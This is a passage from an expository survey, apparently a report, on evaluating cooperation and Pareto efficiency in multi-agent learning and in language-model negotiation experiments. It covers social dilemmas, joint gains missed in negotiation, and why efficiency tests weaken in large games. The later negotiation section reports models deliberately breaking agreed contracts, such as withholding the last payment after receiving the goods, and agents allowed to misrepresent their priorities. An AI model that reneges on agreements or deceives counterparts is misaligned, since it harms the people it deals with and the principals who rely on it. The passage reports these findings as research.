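Much of the research uses *sequential social dilemmas*, games with many steps in which agents gain individually from behavior that leaves the group worse off. In Clean Up, for example, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing unless someone cleans a river, which earns no reward. The usual score is the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns.

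Melting Pot, a set of test games from Google DeepMind, places the agents under test among unfamiliar background players. Its score is the average return of the agents under test, excluding the background players. The table shows the prisoner's dilemma scored in several ways.

| Score | Both cooperate (3, 3) | Player 1 exploits player 2 (5, 0) | Both defect (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 6 | 5 | 2 |
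| Per-capita return, with only player 1 under test | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Total × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 6 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Pareto-efficient | yes | yes | no |

Nash welfare here is Mohamed and colleagues' version, which adds 1 to each return, takes the geometric mean, and subtracts 1. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all returns are equal. Melting Pot's score is the only one of the four that ranks exploitation highest. It rewards cooperation when background players reciprocate or retaliate, but it rewards exploiting players that cooperate unconditionally.

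The *price of anarchy* is the largest possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. It is 6/2 = 3 in the prisoner's dilemma. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky it is 5/2, because in the worst equilibrium both players randomize and their total is only 2. Even if we count only equilibria without randomizing, it is 5/4, so choosing Stravinsky together counts as a loss although it is Pareto efficient. The price of anarchy depends only on the game and its equilibria, so we cannot use it to tell a cooperative agent from a selfish one in the same game.

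Clean Up gives the clearest evidence against scoring by total return alone. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments with five agents, the most productive group collected 1,530 apples. Its agents could see each other's rewards and gained when the others did well. But the group's Nash welfare was only 70. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing.

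Another group, whose agents disliked inequality and estimated each other's rewards from what they observed, collected about 12 percent fewer apples. Each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, and Nash welfare was 270. Neither result is a Pareto improvement on the other, because moving to the larger total would raise the richest agent's return from about 270 to 510 and lower the poorest agent's from about 270 to zero. Across all the settings the researchers tried, the method that scored highest on collective return had access to others' rewards, while the one that scored highest on Nash welfare did not.

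### What "Pareto proximity" measures in the 41-model study

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* scores language models by their "Pareto proximity", where 0 means the Pareto optimum and 1 means the Nash equilibrium, so a lower score is closer to the optimum despite the name. The score appears to compare a model's average action with two reference actions for each game, rather than measure how far payoffs are from the Pareto frontier.

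The difference matters in the study's common-pool game. Ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and whatever is left triples and is shared equally. In one reference outcome, everyone takes nothing and gets 30. In the other, the Nash reference, everyone takes 10 and gets 10. If three players take 10 and the others take nothing, the three get 31 each and the others get 21. This outcome is Pareto efficient because 93 is the most the three can get together, and any change would leave at least one of them worse off. But average extraction is 3, which is 30 percent of the way to the Nash reference.

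The reference actions also do not separate cooperation from self-interest in the Weakest-Link game, where each player's payoff is twice the group's lowest effort minus the player's own effort. It is efficient for everyone to choose the maximum effort of 10, but this is also a Nash equilibrium. Models came close to this optimum in 64 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent in the common-pool game, where restraint requires a sacrifice.

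The study's measures of behavior have some practical value. Models that took more from a shared pool in a team-production game later wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality scientific reports in teams. The other games gave mixed results. Higher effort in Weakest-Link predicted more accurate but less complete reports, and models that took more in the common-pool game wrote reports that scored higher on quality.

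### Training for the frontier or for fairness

In *Phi-Actor-Critic*, Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) describe their method as steering agents toward Pareto-efficient correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal can coordinate the agents' actions. The method maximizes the sum of the agents' expected returns while limiting each agent's regret. A solution is Pareto-efficient among the policies that satisfy the regret limits, but a policy that violates them could still be better for every agent.

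They tested it in Melting Pot's Harvest game, where apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many.

| Method | Collective return | Gini coefficient | Total × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

MAPPO and QMIX are standard multi-agent learning methods. Phi-Actor-Critic had the highest total return, and MAPPO had the most equal returns. Phi-Actor-Critic's combined score was only slightly higher than MAPPO's, and squaring the equality term would put MAPPO ahead, 78 to 74.

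Other methods build fairness into what each agent learns. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) rewards agents for raising others' future returns and for making those returns more equal. Considering future returns helps because agents earn rewards at different times. In Clean Up, an agent that has just eaten seems better off than one that is cleaning, even if the cleaner is about to reach new apples. Mohamed and colleagues think this is why inequality-averse agents that saw only each other's past rewards did poorly.

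*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) comes closer to the Pareto criterion. At each learning step, an agent calculates which change would raise its own return and which would raise the group's. If the two changes conflict, the method uses the one that raises the lower return, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. This guarantees that neither return falls, so agents don't have to sacrifice their own return to raise the total. But an agent that already exploits others never has to give up any of its return.

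### When the total is the right objective

Total return ranks every pair of outcomes, so a training algorithm always has a number to increase. The Pareto comparison doesn't rank two outcomes when one agent gains and another loses, which happens constantly during training. Total return is also the natural objective when one organization owns all the agents, as with robots in a warehouse. And if agents have an equal chance of each role, maximizing the total also maximizes every agent's expected return. In Escape Room, assigning roles at random would give each agent an average return of 3.4, but the trained agents kept the same roles.

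A shared reward gives an individual agent a less clear training signal. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents cannot tell from the reward whose action earned it. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma environments, adds that agents can become lazy and rely on the others' work. Agents with identical rewards can also fail to coordinate. Garrido-Merchán points out that a central planner can choose any of several equally good joint plans, but agents that learn separately may each choose actions from a different plan.

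Agents may not need to share their rewards equally to cooperate. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) lets each agent keep a fraction $s$ of its reward and divide the rest among the others. With $n$ agents, $s = 1/n$ makes everyone maximize the total reward. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator gets $5s$ for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is better when agents keep less than 60 percent of their rewards. Below that level, cooperating is also better against a defector.

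Total return is hardest to defend as a measure of cooperation when agents represent different principals who cannot pay each other. It then depends on an arbitrary choice of units, does not reflect how the agents divide the gains, and can be highest at an outcome that some principals would refuse. A high total in such a game is weak evidence of cooperation unless every agent also gets at least its disagreement payoff. In Escape Room, the three agents that always pull the lever get less than their disagreement payoffs, even when the group reaches the maximum total of 17.

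## Joint gains missed in multi-issue negotiation by people and language models

When both players can see every payoff in a table, finding the efficient outcomes takes little skill. Most real negotiations are harder because they cover several issues and each side knows only its own priorities. Two negotiators can reach a deal and never learn that a different one would have been better for both. Psychologists have studied this failure in people for decades, and recent experiments find it in language models too.

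### Where the joint gains come from

Suppose an employer and a job applicant must agree on a salary and the number of remote days. Each side divides 100 points between the two issues. The applicant puts 80 on remote days and 20 on salary, while the employer puts 20 on remote days and 80 on salary. A partial win on an issue earns a proportional share of its points.

| Agreement | Applicant | Employer |
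|---|---|---|
| Middle salary, half the days at home | 50 | 50 |
| Lowest salary, every day at home | 80 | 80 |
| Highest salary, every day in the office | 20 | 20 |
| Highest salary, every day at home | 100 | 0 |

Trading across issues, also called logrolling, leaves both sides much better off than the fair-looking option of splitting both issues evenly. Starting from the even split, the applicant can give up one percentage point of the salary range for one percentage point of the days at home. Each side gains 0.8 points on the issue it cares about more and loses 0.2 on the other. They can keep swapping until one issue is settled entirely in favor of the side that values it more, so a compromise on both issues is never efficient here.

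The applicant can miss these gains by wrongly assuming that the employer also puts 80 points on working from home and 20 on salary. The applicant then believes that the employer's score is always 100 minus their own. Every deal looks efficient, as in a constant-sum game, so the applicant sees no reason to look for a trade.

A negotiation may also include a *compatible issue*, on which both sides want the same thing. Suppose both want the applicant to start immediately, and this is worth 20 more points to each. If each assumes that the other wants a later date, they may settle on one in the middle and get only 10 points each. Either could have avoided this loss by saying what they wanted. But people may also hide their preferences deliberately. An applicant who realizes that the employer wants an early start can pretend to prefer a late one and "concede" the date in return for a higher salary.

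### What people miss

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies comparing how accurately people judged the other side's interests with how well they negotiated. Most people at first expected the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who corrected this belief mostly did so in the first few minutes, and people who learned early earned more than those who learned late. A substantial number never realized that both sides wanted the same thing on an issue, and settled for a worse agreement.

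The error of assuming that all interests are opposed turned out to be unrelated to the error of missing an issue on which both sides want the same thing. A negotiator might therefore find the trade between salary and working from home but still compromise on the start date, even though both sides want the same one.

In a companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, Thompson and Hastie analyzed the comments participants made as they negotiated. They identified six differences between the perceptions of biased and accurate negotiators after five minutes. Whether people could disprove a false belief early mattered more than whether they started with one.

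Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, combined 32 experiments on people who had compatible interests but settled on an agreement that was worse for both sides than another readily available one. Some did so even when they knew that their interests were compatible.

Taking part in a negotiation may make shared interests harder to see. In the first experiment of *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators they watched were. In the second, high involvement made neutral observers more accurate and partisan observers less accurate.

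### Language models against a random acceptable deal

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, built 40 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues and five possible settlements per issue. Two issues allowed a trade, the sides' interests were directly opposed on one and compatible on another, and the last mattered little. Each side had a private table of 100 points and was supposed to refuse any deal worth less than 30 percent of its maximum. Each negotiation had only 3,125 possible packages, so the researchers could check them all to find the exact Pareto frontier.

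Agents from two model families, which the paper does not name, played each negotiation four times. The researchers swapped the models' roles and varied whether they told the agents to be honest about their priorities or allowed them to misrepresent those priorities. Of the 160 pairs, 96.2 percent reached agreement, after about six turns on average.

The researchers compared these deals with a package drawn at random from all those that both sides should accept.

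| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable package |
|---|---|---|
| On the Pareto frontier | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best settlement of the compatible issue missed | 76.6% | 75.2% |

The test in the first row is strict, because a deal that is one step off on one issue counts the same as a terrible one. Only one of the 154 deals reached the frontier. The loss of joint value is more informative. By that measure, the agents beat the random package but closed only about 15 percent of the gap between it and the best possible deal. On the compatible issue, they did no better than chance.

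Pairs lost 19.5 percent of the joint value when told to be honest and 21.6 percent when allowed to misrepresent their priorities, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Deception therefore cannot explain most of the loss.

Li and colleagues tested what one model could learn about the other side's interests from the finished transcripts. It correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and identified the compatible issue 36.9 percent of the time.

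They then showed the same transcripts to the model as an outside reader with its own point table. When the model's priorities matched those of the person it was judging, it correctly named that person's top priority 66.6 percent of the time. When its priorities were reversed, accuracy fell to 51.6 percent, although the transcripts were identical. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and calling the partner senior or junior did not change it at all.

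The reader was partly assuming that others wanted what it wanted. In the job offer example, an applicant who does this will think the employer cares most about working from home, and that belief keeps the applicant from seeing the trade. This may also be why reading as an outsider did not help the model as it helped people, since the model always had its own stake in such deals and the neutral human observers had none.

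### Telling agents what the other side wants

If agents missed joint gains only because they inferred their partner's priorities poorly, telling them those priorities would solve the problem. In their simulated car sales, Cosentino and colleagues gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked summary of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations per condition, using agents based on Qwen3-235B. The table uses the 0-to-1 payoff scale described earlier.

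| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the total by about 5 percent. Informing only the seller helped the buyer and hurt the seller. Repeating the experiment with DeepSeek-R1 produced the same pattern, with the buyer gaining 0.070 and the seller losing 0.016.

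In their written reasoning, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities and the direction of those preferences with over 70 percent accuracy by the middle of the negotiation, so they had not simply overlooked the information. One buyer noted before making any offer that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and liked annual servicing.

Sellers mostly used what they knew to accommodate the buyer and did not ask for enough in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the Qwen buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price than sellers who got their own choice.

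The researchers also required both agents to plan a trade before every offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. This did not bring deals closer to the frontier, and among informed Qwen agents it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13 to 20 percent. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment if the seller would allow 7,000 dollars for its old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to 5,000 dollars. Each proposal made sense alone, but the seller's undid the trade the buyer had proposed instead of building on it.

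Information did reduce the average distance to the frontier, from 0.084 to 0.053 with Qwen and from 0.109 to 0.074 with DeepSeek. But these averages cover only completed deals. In those Qwen runs, informed agents failed to agree 13 percent of the time and uninformed agents 5 percent. If we count each failure as zero for both sides, uninformed pairs have a slightly higher average total, about 1.05 against 1.01 for informed pairs.

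### Efficient deals and even deals

AgenticPay, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests agents on 160 tasks involving online shopping, food delivery, taxi rides and apartment rentals. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, and others are markets with several of each. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct and InternVL3-38B. Each model negotiated against itself, and the share of negotiations that ran out of time was 0.6 percent for Gemini and at most 8.2 percent for the others.

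On average, the agreed contracts captured 67 percent of the largest possible joint surplus with Gemini and 57 percent with InternVL3, and the other models fell in between. Claude came within 5 percent of the frontier most often, in 21.2 percent of agreements, compared with 14.5 percent for GPT-5.4.

Liu and colleagues also counted contracts that were both efficient, meaning near the frontier, and reasonably even. Their standard allows splits as uneven as about 72–28 on the frontier, but only 8.5 percent of Claude's agreements and 8.1 percent of GPT-5.4's met both conditions, and no model exceeded 8.9 percent. More than half of Claude's efficient contracts were too lopsided to qualify. Claude produced efficient contracts much more often than GPT-5.4, but the two models produced contracts that were both efficient and reasonably even about equally often.

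In the markets, part of the shortfall may come from choosing the wrong partner, because the benchmark compares each deal with the best deal that any buyer and seller could have made. But even when one buyer faced one seller, Gemini obtained only 58 percent of the possible surplus, counting failures and deals that hurt one side as zero.

Counting such results as zero across all tasks lowers the average to 54 percent for Gemini and 29 percent for InternVL3. Time-outs were too rare to explain most of this drop, so many agreed contracts must have left a buyer or seller worse off than with no deal.

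### Contracts when deliveries can go wrong

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in this group of experiments, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on catering contracts. A customer and a supplier agreed on prices, deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. Depending on the version, ingredient prices could change, food could spoil and deliveries to the supplier could go missing. Agents could write any terms, so they had to work out what a contract was worth by considering what would happen under it.

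The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. When nothing depended on chance, their contracts were fairly efficient, and some were on the Pareto frontier. In one of the two versions with the most uncertainty, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. In the other, seven did. Across all six versions, 15.1 percent of the contracts failed to benefit both sides.

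Private information does not fully explain these results. A simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them could reach mutually beneficial contracts without revealing its private information, even in the most uncertain versions. It did better than most of the language models.

The models also added *contingency clauses* only when prompted. These clauses set out what happens if something goes wrong, for example that a missed delivery will be added to the next one. They can raise both sides' expected payoffs, but when the models were told to consider them, the resulting contracts were hardly more reliable.

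### Four possible explanations

The experiments point to poor inference, poor search, anchoring on early numbers and eagerness to agree as possible causes.

Li and colleagues found that negotiators made clear errors about what the other side wanted, but these errors were only weakly related to the quality of the deals. Pairs with above-average accuracy lost 20.0 percent of the joint value, and the rest lost 21.3 percent. The more accurate pairs did settle the compatible issue correctly more often (26.7 percent against 18.8 percent). Cosentino and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because they controlled who received a summary of the partner's priorities. The summary removed about a third of the distance to the frontier, so poor inference explains part of the loss. The remaining distance may be partly because the summary ranked the priorities but did not give their exact weights.

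An agent that knows what both sides want still has to search thousands or more possible packages for a good one. The failed trade plans suggest that agents have trouble combining several exchanges into one deal. They did much better when fewer terms affected the joint value, as in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, where only the quantity did. The good results for catering contracts without uncertainty also support this.

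Search and inference are hard to separate, because an agent can recognize a good package only if it has some idea of what the other side wants. On part of AgenticPay, Qwen3-VL scored 20.3 out of 100 without a step for reasoning about its opponent and 24.5 with that step. Having it simulate the opponent and choose among several candidate replies raised the score only to 25.9.

**Anchoring.** In the car sales, the first price proposed predicted the final price much better than how much either side cared about price. If a dollar is worth the same to both sides, this affects only who gets the surplus. But these buyers and sellers cared about price to different degrees in each negotiation, so an efficient deal would have given the seller a high price in return for other terms when the seller cared more about price. A price that stays near the opening offer prevents that trade, though the experiment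 does not show how much value was lost.

People and language models can both be too eager to agree. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose a personally disadvantageous option more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal that was worse than their best alternative. Language models also signed contracts that made one side worse off. In the catering negotiations, suppliers accepted a contract after passing over a better one in 14 to 32 percent of negotiations across models, and customers did so in up to 28 percent.

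Some of this eagerness comes from the agents' instructions. Cosentino and colleagues told their agents that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their walk-away value was better than none. They had set that value at the worst feasible contract, so almost any offer exceeded it. An agent with a realistic alternative and no such instructions might hold out longer and find more of the available gains.

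The results best fit the explanation that negotiators search poorly for joint gains, guided by only a rough idea of what the other side wants. Eagerness to agree makes the problem worse by ending the search early. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may search better.

### Skill or goodwill

Agents like these do well on the earlier acceptance test because they agree to nearly every deal that helps both sides. They also accept some deals that hurt themselves, which the test does not penalize. They do badly on the outcome test, but a low efficiency score does not necessarily show a lack of goodwill, because an agent may want a better deal for both sides and fail to find one.

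Ali's voting experiment supports this reading, because the voters approved every plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer rarely offered one without help.

An evaluator can check for the same thing in any negotiation with known payoffs by continuing after the agents agree.

1. Keep their deal as a guaranteed fallback and let them go on negotiating. If they find something better for both, they had stopped too early.
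2. If they do not, show them a package that is better for both. If they accept it, the problem was finding the package.
3. If one of them refuses, ask it to calculate both sides' points for the two deals. An agent that calculates correctly and still refuses is unwilling to accept the improvement, perhaps because it wants a larger share.

Reaching the frontier does not prove an agent's skill or goodwill. In the start-date example, an applicant who agrees to everything the employer wants gets 20 points and the employer gets 120. This deal is efficient, but only the employer needed to know what it wanted.

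An agent that negotiates a good contract may still break it. After the negotiations, Sajja and colleagues had the same three models carry out separate, ready-made contracts with programs that kept their promises as long as the model did. The models broke the contract first in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classified 93.6 percent of customers' violations as deliberate.

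The researchers instructed the models only to maximize their own payoff. Violations fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent when the researchers told the models not to be the first to break a contract or gave them incentives such as the prospect of repeated dealings. How often these models broke contracts therefore depended heavily on the prompt. An efficiency score calculated when the contract is signed would not reflect any of the violations.

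## Constant-sum games and games with many players

A test can record a missed joint gain only if the game offers one. Constant-sum games offer none, and many games with large groups offer almost none, so even a hostile or careless agent can get a perfect score.

### Games with nothing to gain together

Every outcome of a constant-sum game is efficient, so every agent passes the outcome test. The acceptance and search tests can't be applied because there are no Pareto improvements to accept or find, and there is no safe Pareto improvement to adopt. An agent can still fail the equilibrium test, but only by playing badly, for example by always showing heads in matching pennies.

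Every outcome of a game can be Pareto efficient even if the players' total payoff varies, so checking whether the total varies is not enough to detect such games. For example, if we triple one player's payoffs in matching pennies, the total changes from outcome to outcome, but every outcome is still efficient.

*Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games* suggests the number of efficient outcomes as a simple measure of how competitive a game is, but the size of the available gain is a better guide. Three of the four outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma are efficient, so by the first measure it is almost as competitive as a constant-sum game. Yet moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation triples both players' payoffs.

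When that gain is small, noise can make it hard to detect. Suppose that in each round either of two agents is equally likely to win $10 from the other, and each also gets 10 cents if both follow a simple convention. In coco value terms, this game is almost entirely competitive. An evaluator who sees only one agent's payoffs needs about 40,000 rounds before the 10-cent gain is twice the standard error of the average payoff.

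Adding the two agents' payoffs cancels the 10-dollar transfers and shows the gain immediately, but only if the payoffs are in comparable units. If the evaluator overvalues one agent's dollars by 5 percent, each transfer changes the measured total by 50 cents, which is more than the 20 cents the agents can gain together.

### A fixed menu of outcomes

Adding players makes Pareto improvements rarer because a change has to satisfy more of them. *The Number of Outcomes in the Pareto-Optimal Set of Discrete Bargaining Games* (1981) studies $n$ players who must choose one of $m$ outcomes, where each player is equally likely to rank the outcomes in any order.

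A given alternative is better for one player with probability 1/2, and better for all $n$ players with probability $1/2^n$. There are $m-1$ alternatives, so the chance that at least one of them dominates a given outcome is at most

$$\frac{m-1}{2^n}.$$

With 100 outcomes and ten players, this is 99/1,024, so on average at least 90 percent of outcomes are efficient.

With two players the bound is greater than 1 and tells us nothing, but we can find the exact share by listing the outcomes from player 1's favorite to least favorite. The outcome in place $j$ is efficient only if player 2 prefers it to all those above it, which has probability $1/j$. The expected number of efficient outcomes is therefore $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/100$, or about 5.2. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give a formula for any number of players, which leads to these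 results for 100 outcomes:

| Players | Average share of outcomes that are efficient |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 73% |
| 10 | 94% |

With enough players, a game usually has no Pareto improvements. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that this happens in a game with $m$ outcomes once the number of players is well above $2.885 \ln m$, which is about 13 for 100 outcomes. With 20 players, the chance that any of the 100 outcomes dominates another is below 1 percent. Such a game is as uninformative a test as a constant-sum game.

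Engineers face the same problem when they compare designs on many objectives, such as cost, weight and safety. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) generated random problems with 1,024 possible solutions. Fewer than 5 percent of solutions were efficient with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with 20. In engineering, a single decision maker can choose weights and combine the objectives into one sum, but when each objective is a different player's payoff, choosing weights means deciding whose interests count for more.

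### When the menu grows with the group

The conclusion that almost every outcome is efficient in large groups depends on holding the number of outcomes fixed as players are added. But if each of $n$ players has $k$ actions, there are $k^n$ outcomes, so each new player multiplies the number of outcomes by $k$.

To see which effect is stronger, take a typical outcome and let $v_i$ be the share of other outcomes that player $i$ prefers to it. With independent random payoffs, $v_i$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A random alternative is better for everyone with probability $v_1 v_2 \cdots v_n$. Since $-\ln v_i$ averages 1, this product is typically around $e^{-n}$ when there are many players. The number of alternatives that dominate a typical outcome is therefore roughly

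$$k^n e^{-n} = \left(\frac{k}{e}\right)^n.$$

Because $e$ is about 2.72, this number shrinks to zero when players have two actions and grows without limit when they have three or more. The share of efficient outcomes therefore tends to 1 for $k = 2$ and to 0 for $k \geq 3$. Jacobovic and Zuk prove the general result that the threshold occurs when the number of players equals the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes.

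| Players | Efficient share with two actions each | Efficient share with three actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 31% |
| 10 | 76% | 30% |
| 100 | over 99% | about 15% |

The decline with three actions is so slow that the limit says little about games of practical size.

Letting players agree on lotteries can only reduce the share of efficient outcomes. The reduction is small when the set of outcomes is fixed and there are many players. If an outcome is some player's unique favorite, any lottery that includes another outcome makes that player worse off, so the outcome remains efficient. With 100 outcomes and 300 players, about 95 percent of outcomes are at least one player's unique favorite.

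When the number of outcomes grows with the number of players, allowing lotteries reverses the result for two actions. An outcome that no lottery dominates must maximize some weighted sum of payoffs. Suppose payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Even with the weights that most favor a typical outcome, a random alternative has a higher sum with probability roughly $e^{-0.38n}$. There are $2^n$, or about $e^{0.69n}$, alternatives, so many of them have a higher sum. The share of pure outcomes that are efficient therefore tends to 0 for two actions as well.

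Real games also have structure that random payoffs lack. Suppose ten players can each contribute to a common project at a cost of 1, and each contribution gives 0.3 to every player. If all contribute, each gets 2. When six or fewer contribute, free riders get at most 1.8, so everyone would be better off if all contributed. When seven to nine contribute, free riders get at least 2.1, and any change would make at least one of them worse off. Only 176 of the 1,024 outcomes (17 percent) are therefore efficient, compared with 76 percent for random payoffs.

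More outcomes are efficient when players' interests conflict. In *Threshold phenomena in k-dominant skylines of random samples*, Hwang, Tsai and Chen (2011) describe a model in which a high payoff for one player tends to come with low payoffs for others. For two players and 100 outcomes, their approximation gives about 18 efficient outcomes, compared with 5 when payoffs are independent.

### Selfish play in large random games

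*How often should one cooperate?* (Taylor, 2010) summarizes J. E. Cohen's 1998 results on how often equilibria in random games are efficient. The results cover only equilibria in which no player randomizes, and efficiency is judged without considering lotteries over outcomes. With two players and two actions each, such an equilibrium is efficient with probability 8/9. The probability falls as the players get more actions, but it stays above $1/e$, or about 37 percent.

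If the number of actions stays fixed and the number of players grows, the probability that an equilibrium is efficient tends to 1. This holds even with three or more actions, when almost all other outcomes are inefficient. At an equilibrium, each player gets the best of $k$ payoffs given what the others do, so the average of $-\ln v_i$ is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ instead of 1. This is more than $\ln k$, so the expected number of alternatives that dominate the equilibrium shrinks to zero. Purely selfish players who reach an equilibrium in a random game with many players will therefore almost always pass the outcome test.

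Equilibria may still fall far short of the best total payoff. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (Quattropani and Scarsini, 2020) studies the average payoff per player in games where each player has two actions. If payoffs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its formulas give an average of 1/2 for a random outcome, 2/3 for an equilibrium and about 0.815 for the best outcome. Moving from the equilibrium to the best outcome would raise the average by more than a fifth, but it would not be a Pareto improvement because about 30 percent of players would lose.

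### One veto among thousands

A change is not a Pareto improvement if it makes even one person worse off. For example, a new road that would save 10,000 people 10 dollars each and cost one person a cent does not qualify. An agent representing that person can block the road and still pass the acceptance test. The agent also passes the outcome test if the only options are to build the road or not, because both are then Pareto efficient.

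Even excellent proposals rarely benefit everyone in a large group. If each player independently has a 99 percent chance of gaining, the chance that everyone gains is about 37 percent in a group of 100 and about 0.004 percent in a group of 1,000. A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. The person who would lose a cent could demand thousands of dollars for agreeing to the road, and the others would still gain by paying.

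### Compensating the losers

The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. In Kaldor's version, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose the road costs one person 500 dollars instead of a cent. If each of the 10,000 winners paid 6 cents, the loser would receive 600 dollars and everyone would gain, so the road passes.

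If the winners actually pay compensation, the road and the payments together are a Pareto improvement. But the Kaldor–Hicks test requires only that they *could* pay. Without the payment, one person is 500 dollars poorer, so the road is not a Pareto improvement. When money is freely transferable, a project passes the test if the total gain in dollars is positive, so a dollar counts the same for rich and poor.

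The test can also give contradictory results when the choice of policy affects what the players can transfer. Suppose policy X gives (3, 1), which transfers could turn into (1, 4), and policy Y gives (1, 3), which transfers could turn into (4, 1). Switching from X to Y passes because (4, 1) dominates (3, 1), and switching back passes because (1, 4) dominates (1, 3).

Offering real compensation is more useful for testing agents. An agent that refuses a payment that more than covers its principal's loss is turning down a Pareto improvement. An evaluator can also check whether agents on the winning side offer to pay without being asked. But when losses are private information, losers have a reason to exaggerate them, so some worthwhile changes will fail even with compensation.

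### Ignoring small losses or a few losers

Another response is to allow approximate domination, for example by ignoring any loss below one dollar. A one-cent loss would then no longer rule out a change, but the evaluator has to decide what counts as a small loss for each player, which again depends on the scale of utilities. Small losses can also add up. A hundred changes that each cost the same person 99 cents would all pass, and together cost that person 99 dollars.

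Rounding payoffs before comparing them prevents losses from building up unnoticed, because the comparison is then ordinary domination on the rounded numbers. It can also make the comparison much more informative. Suppose we record only whether each player wins or loses in a random $n$-player game, where each player has two actions and wins or loses with equal probability in each outcome. A typical outcome has $n/2$ winners, and a random alternative keeps all of them as winners with probability $2^{-n/2}$. About $2^{n/2}$ of the $2^n$ outcomes therefore keep all the winners, and nearly all of these add more. This makes almost every outcome inefficient, whereas almost every outcome is efficient when exact payoffs are compared. But rounding hides large differences within a category and exaggerates tiny differences across the boundary between categories.

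An evaluator could instead ignore a few of the players. Hwang and colleagues study a rule under which one outcome beats another if it is at least as good for $k$ of the players and better for at least one of those $k$. The rule can go in circles, as in this example with three players and $k = 2$:

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

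Players 1 and 3 prefer A to B, players 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and players 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so no outcome is unbeaten. This is common when there are many outcomes. Hwang and colleagues prove that with independent random payoffs and a fixed number of players, the expected number of unbeaten outcomes tends to zero as the number of outcomes grows, even if the rule ignores only one player. Under ordinary domination, the expected number of unbeaten outcomes grows without limit.

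### Gains for part of the group

Coalition-based tests check whether some of the players can make themselves better off through actions they control. These tests can distinguish agents even in constant-sum games, as long as there are at least three players. In standard Diplomacy, for instance, an evaluator can observe whether an agent forms alliances and keeps its promises to allies.

A coalition-based test no longer protects outsiders. Two firms that agree to raise prices benefit their coalition at their customers' expense, so the test could reward collusion.

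There may also be no stable outcome. If three players divide 100 dollars by majority vote, every division is efficient, but some pair can always do better. From (50, 50, 0), player 3 can offer player 2 a split of (0, 60, 40), and player 1 can then make player 3 a better offer. The number of coalitions also grows, from 7 with three players to 1,023 with ten.

### Choosing games with something to gain

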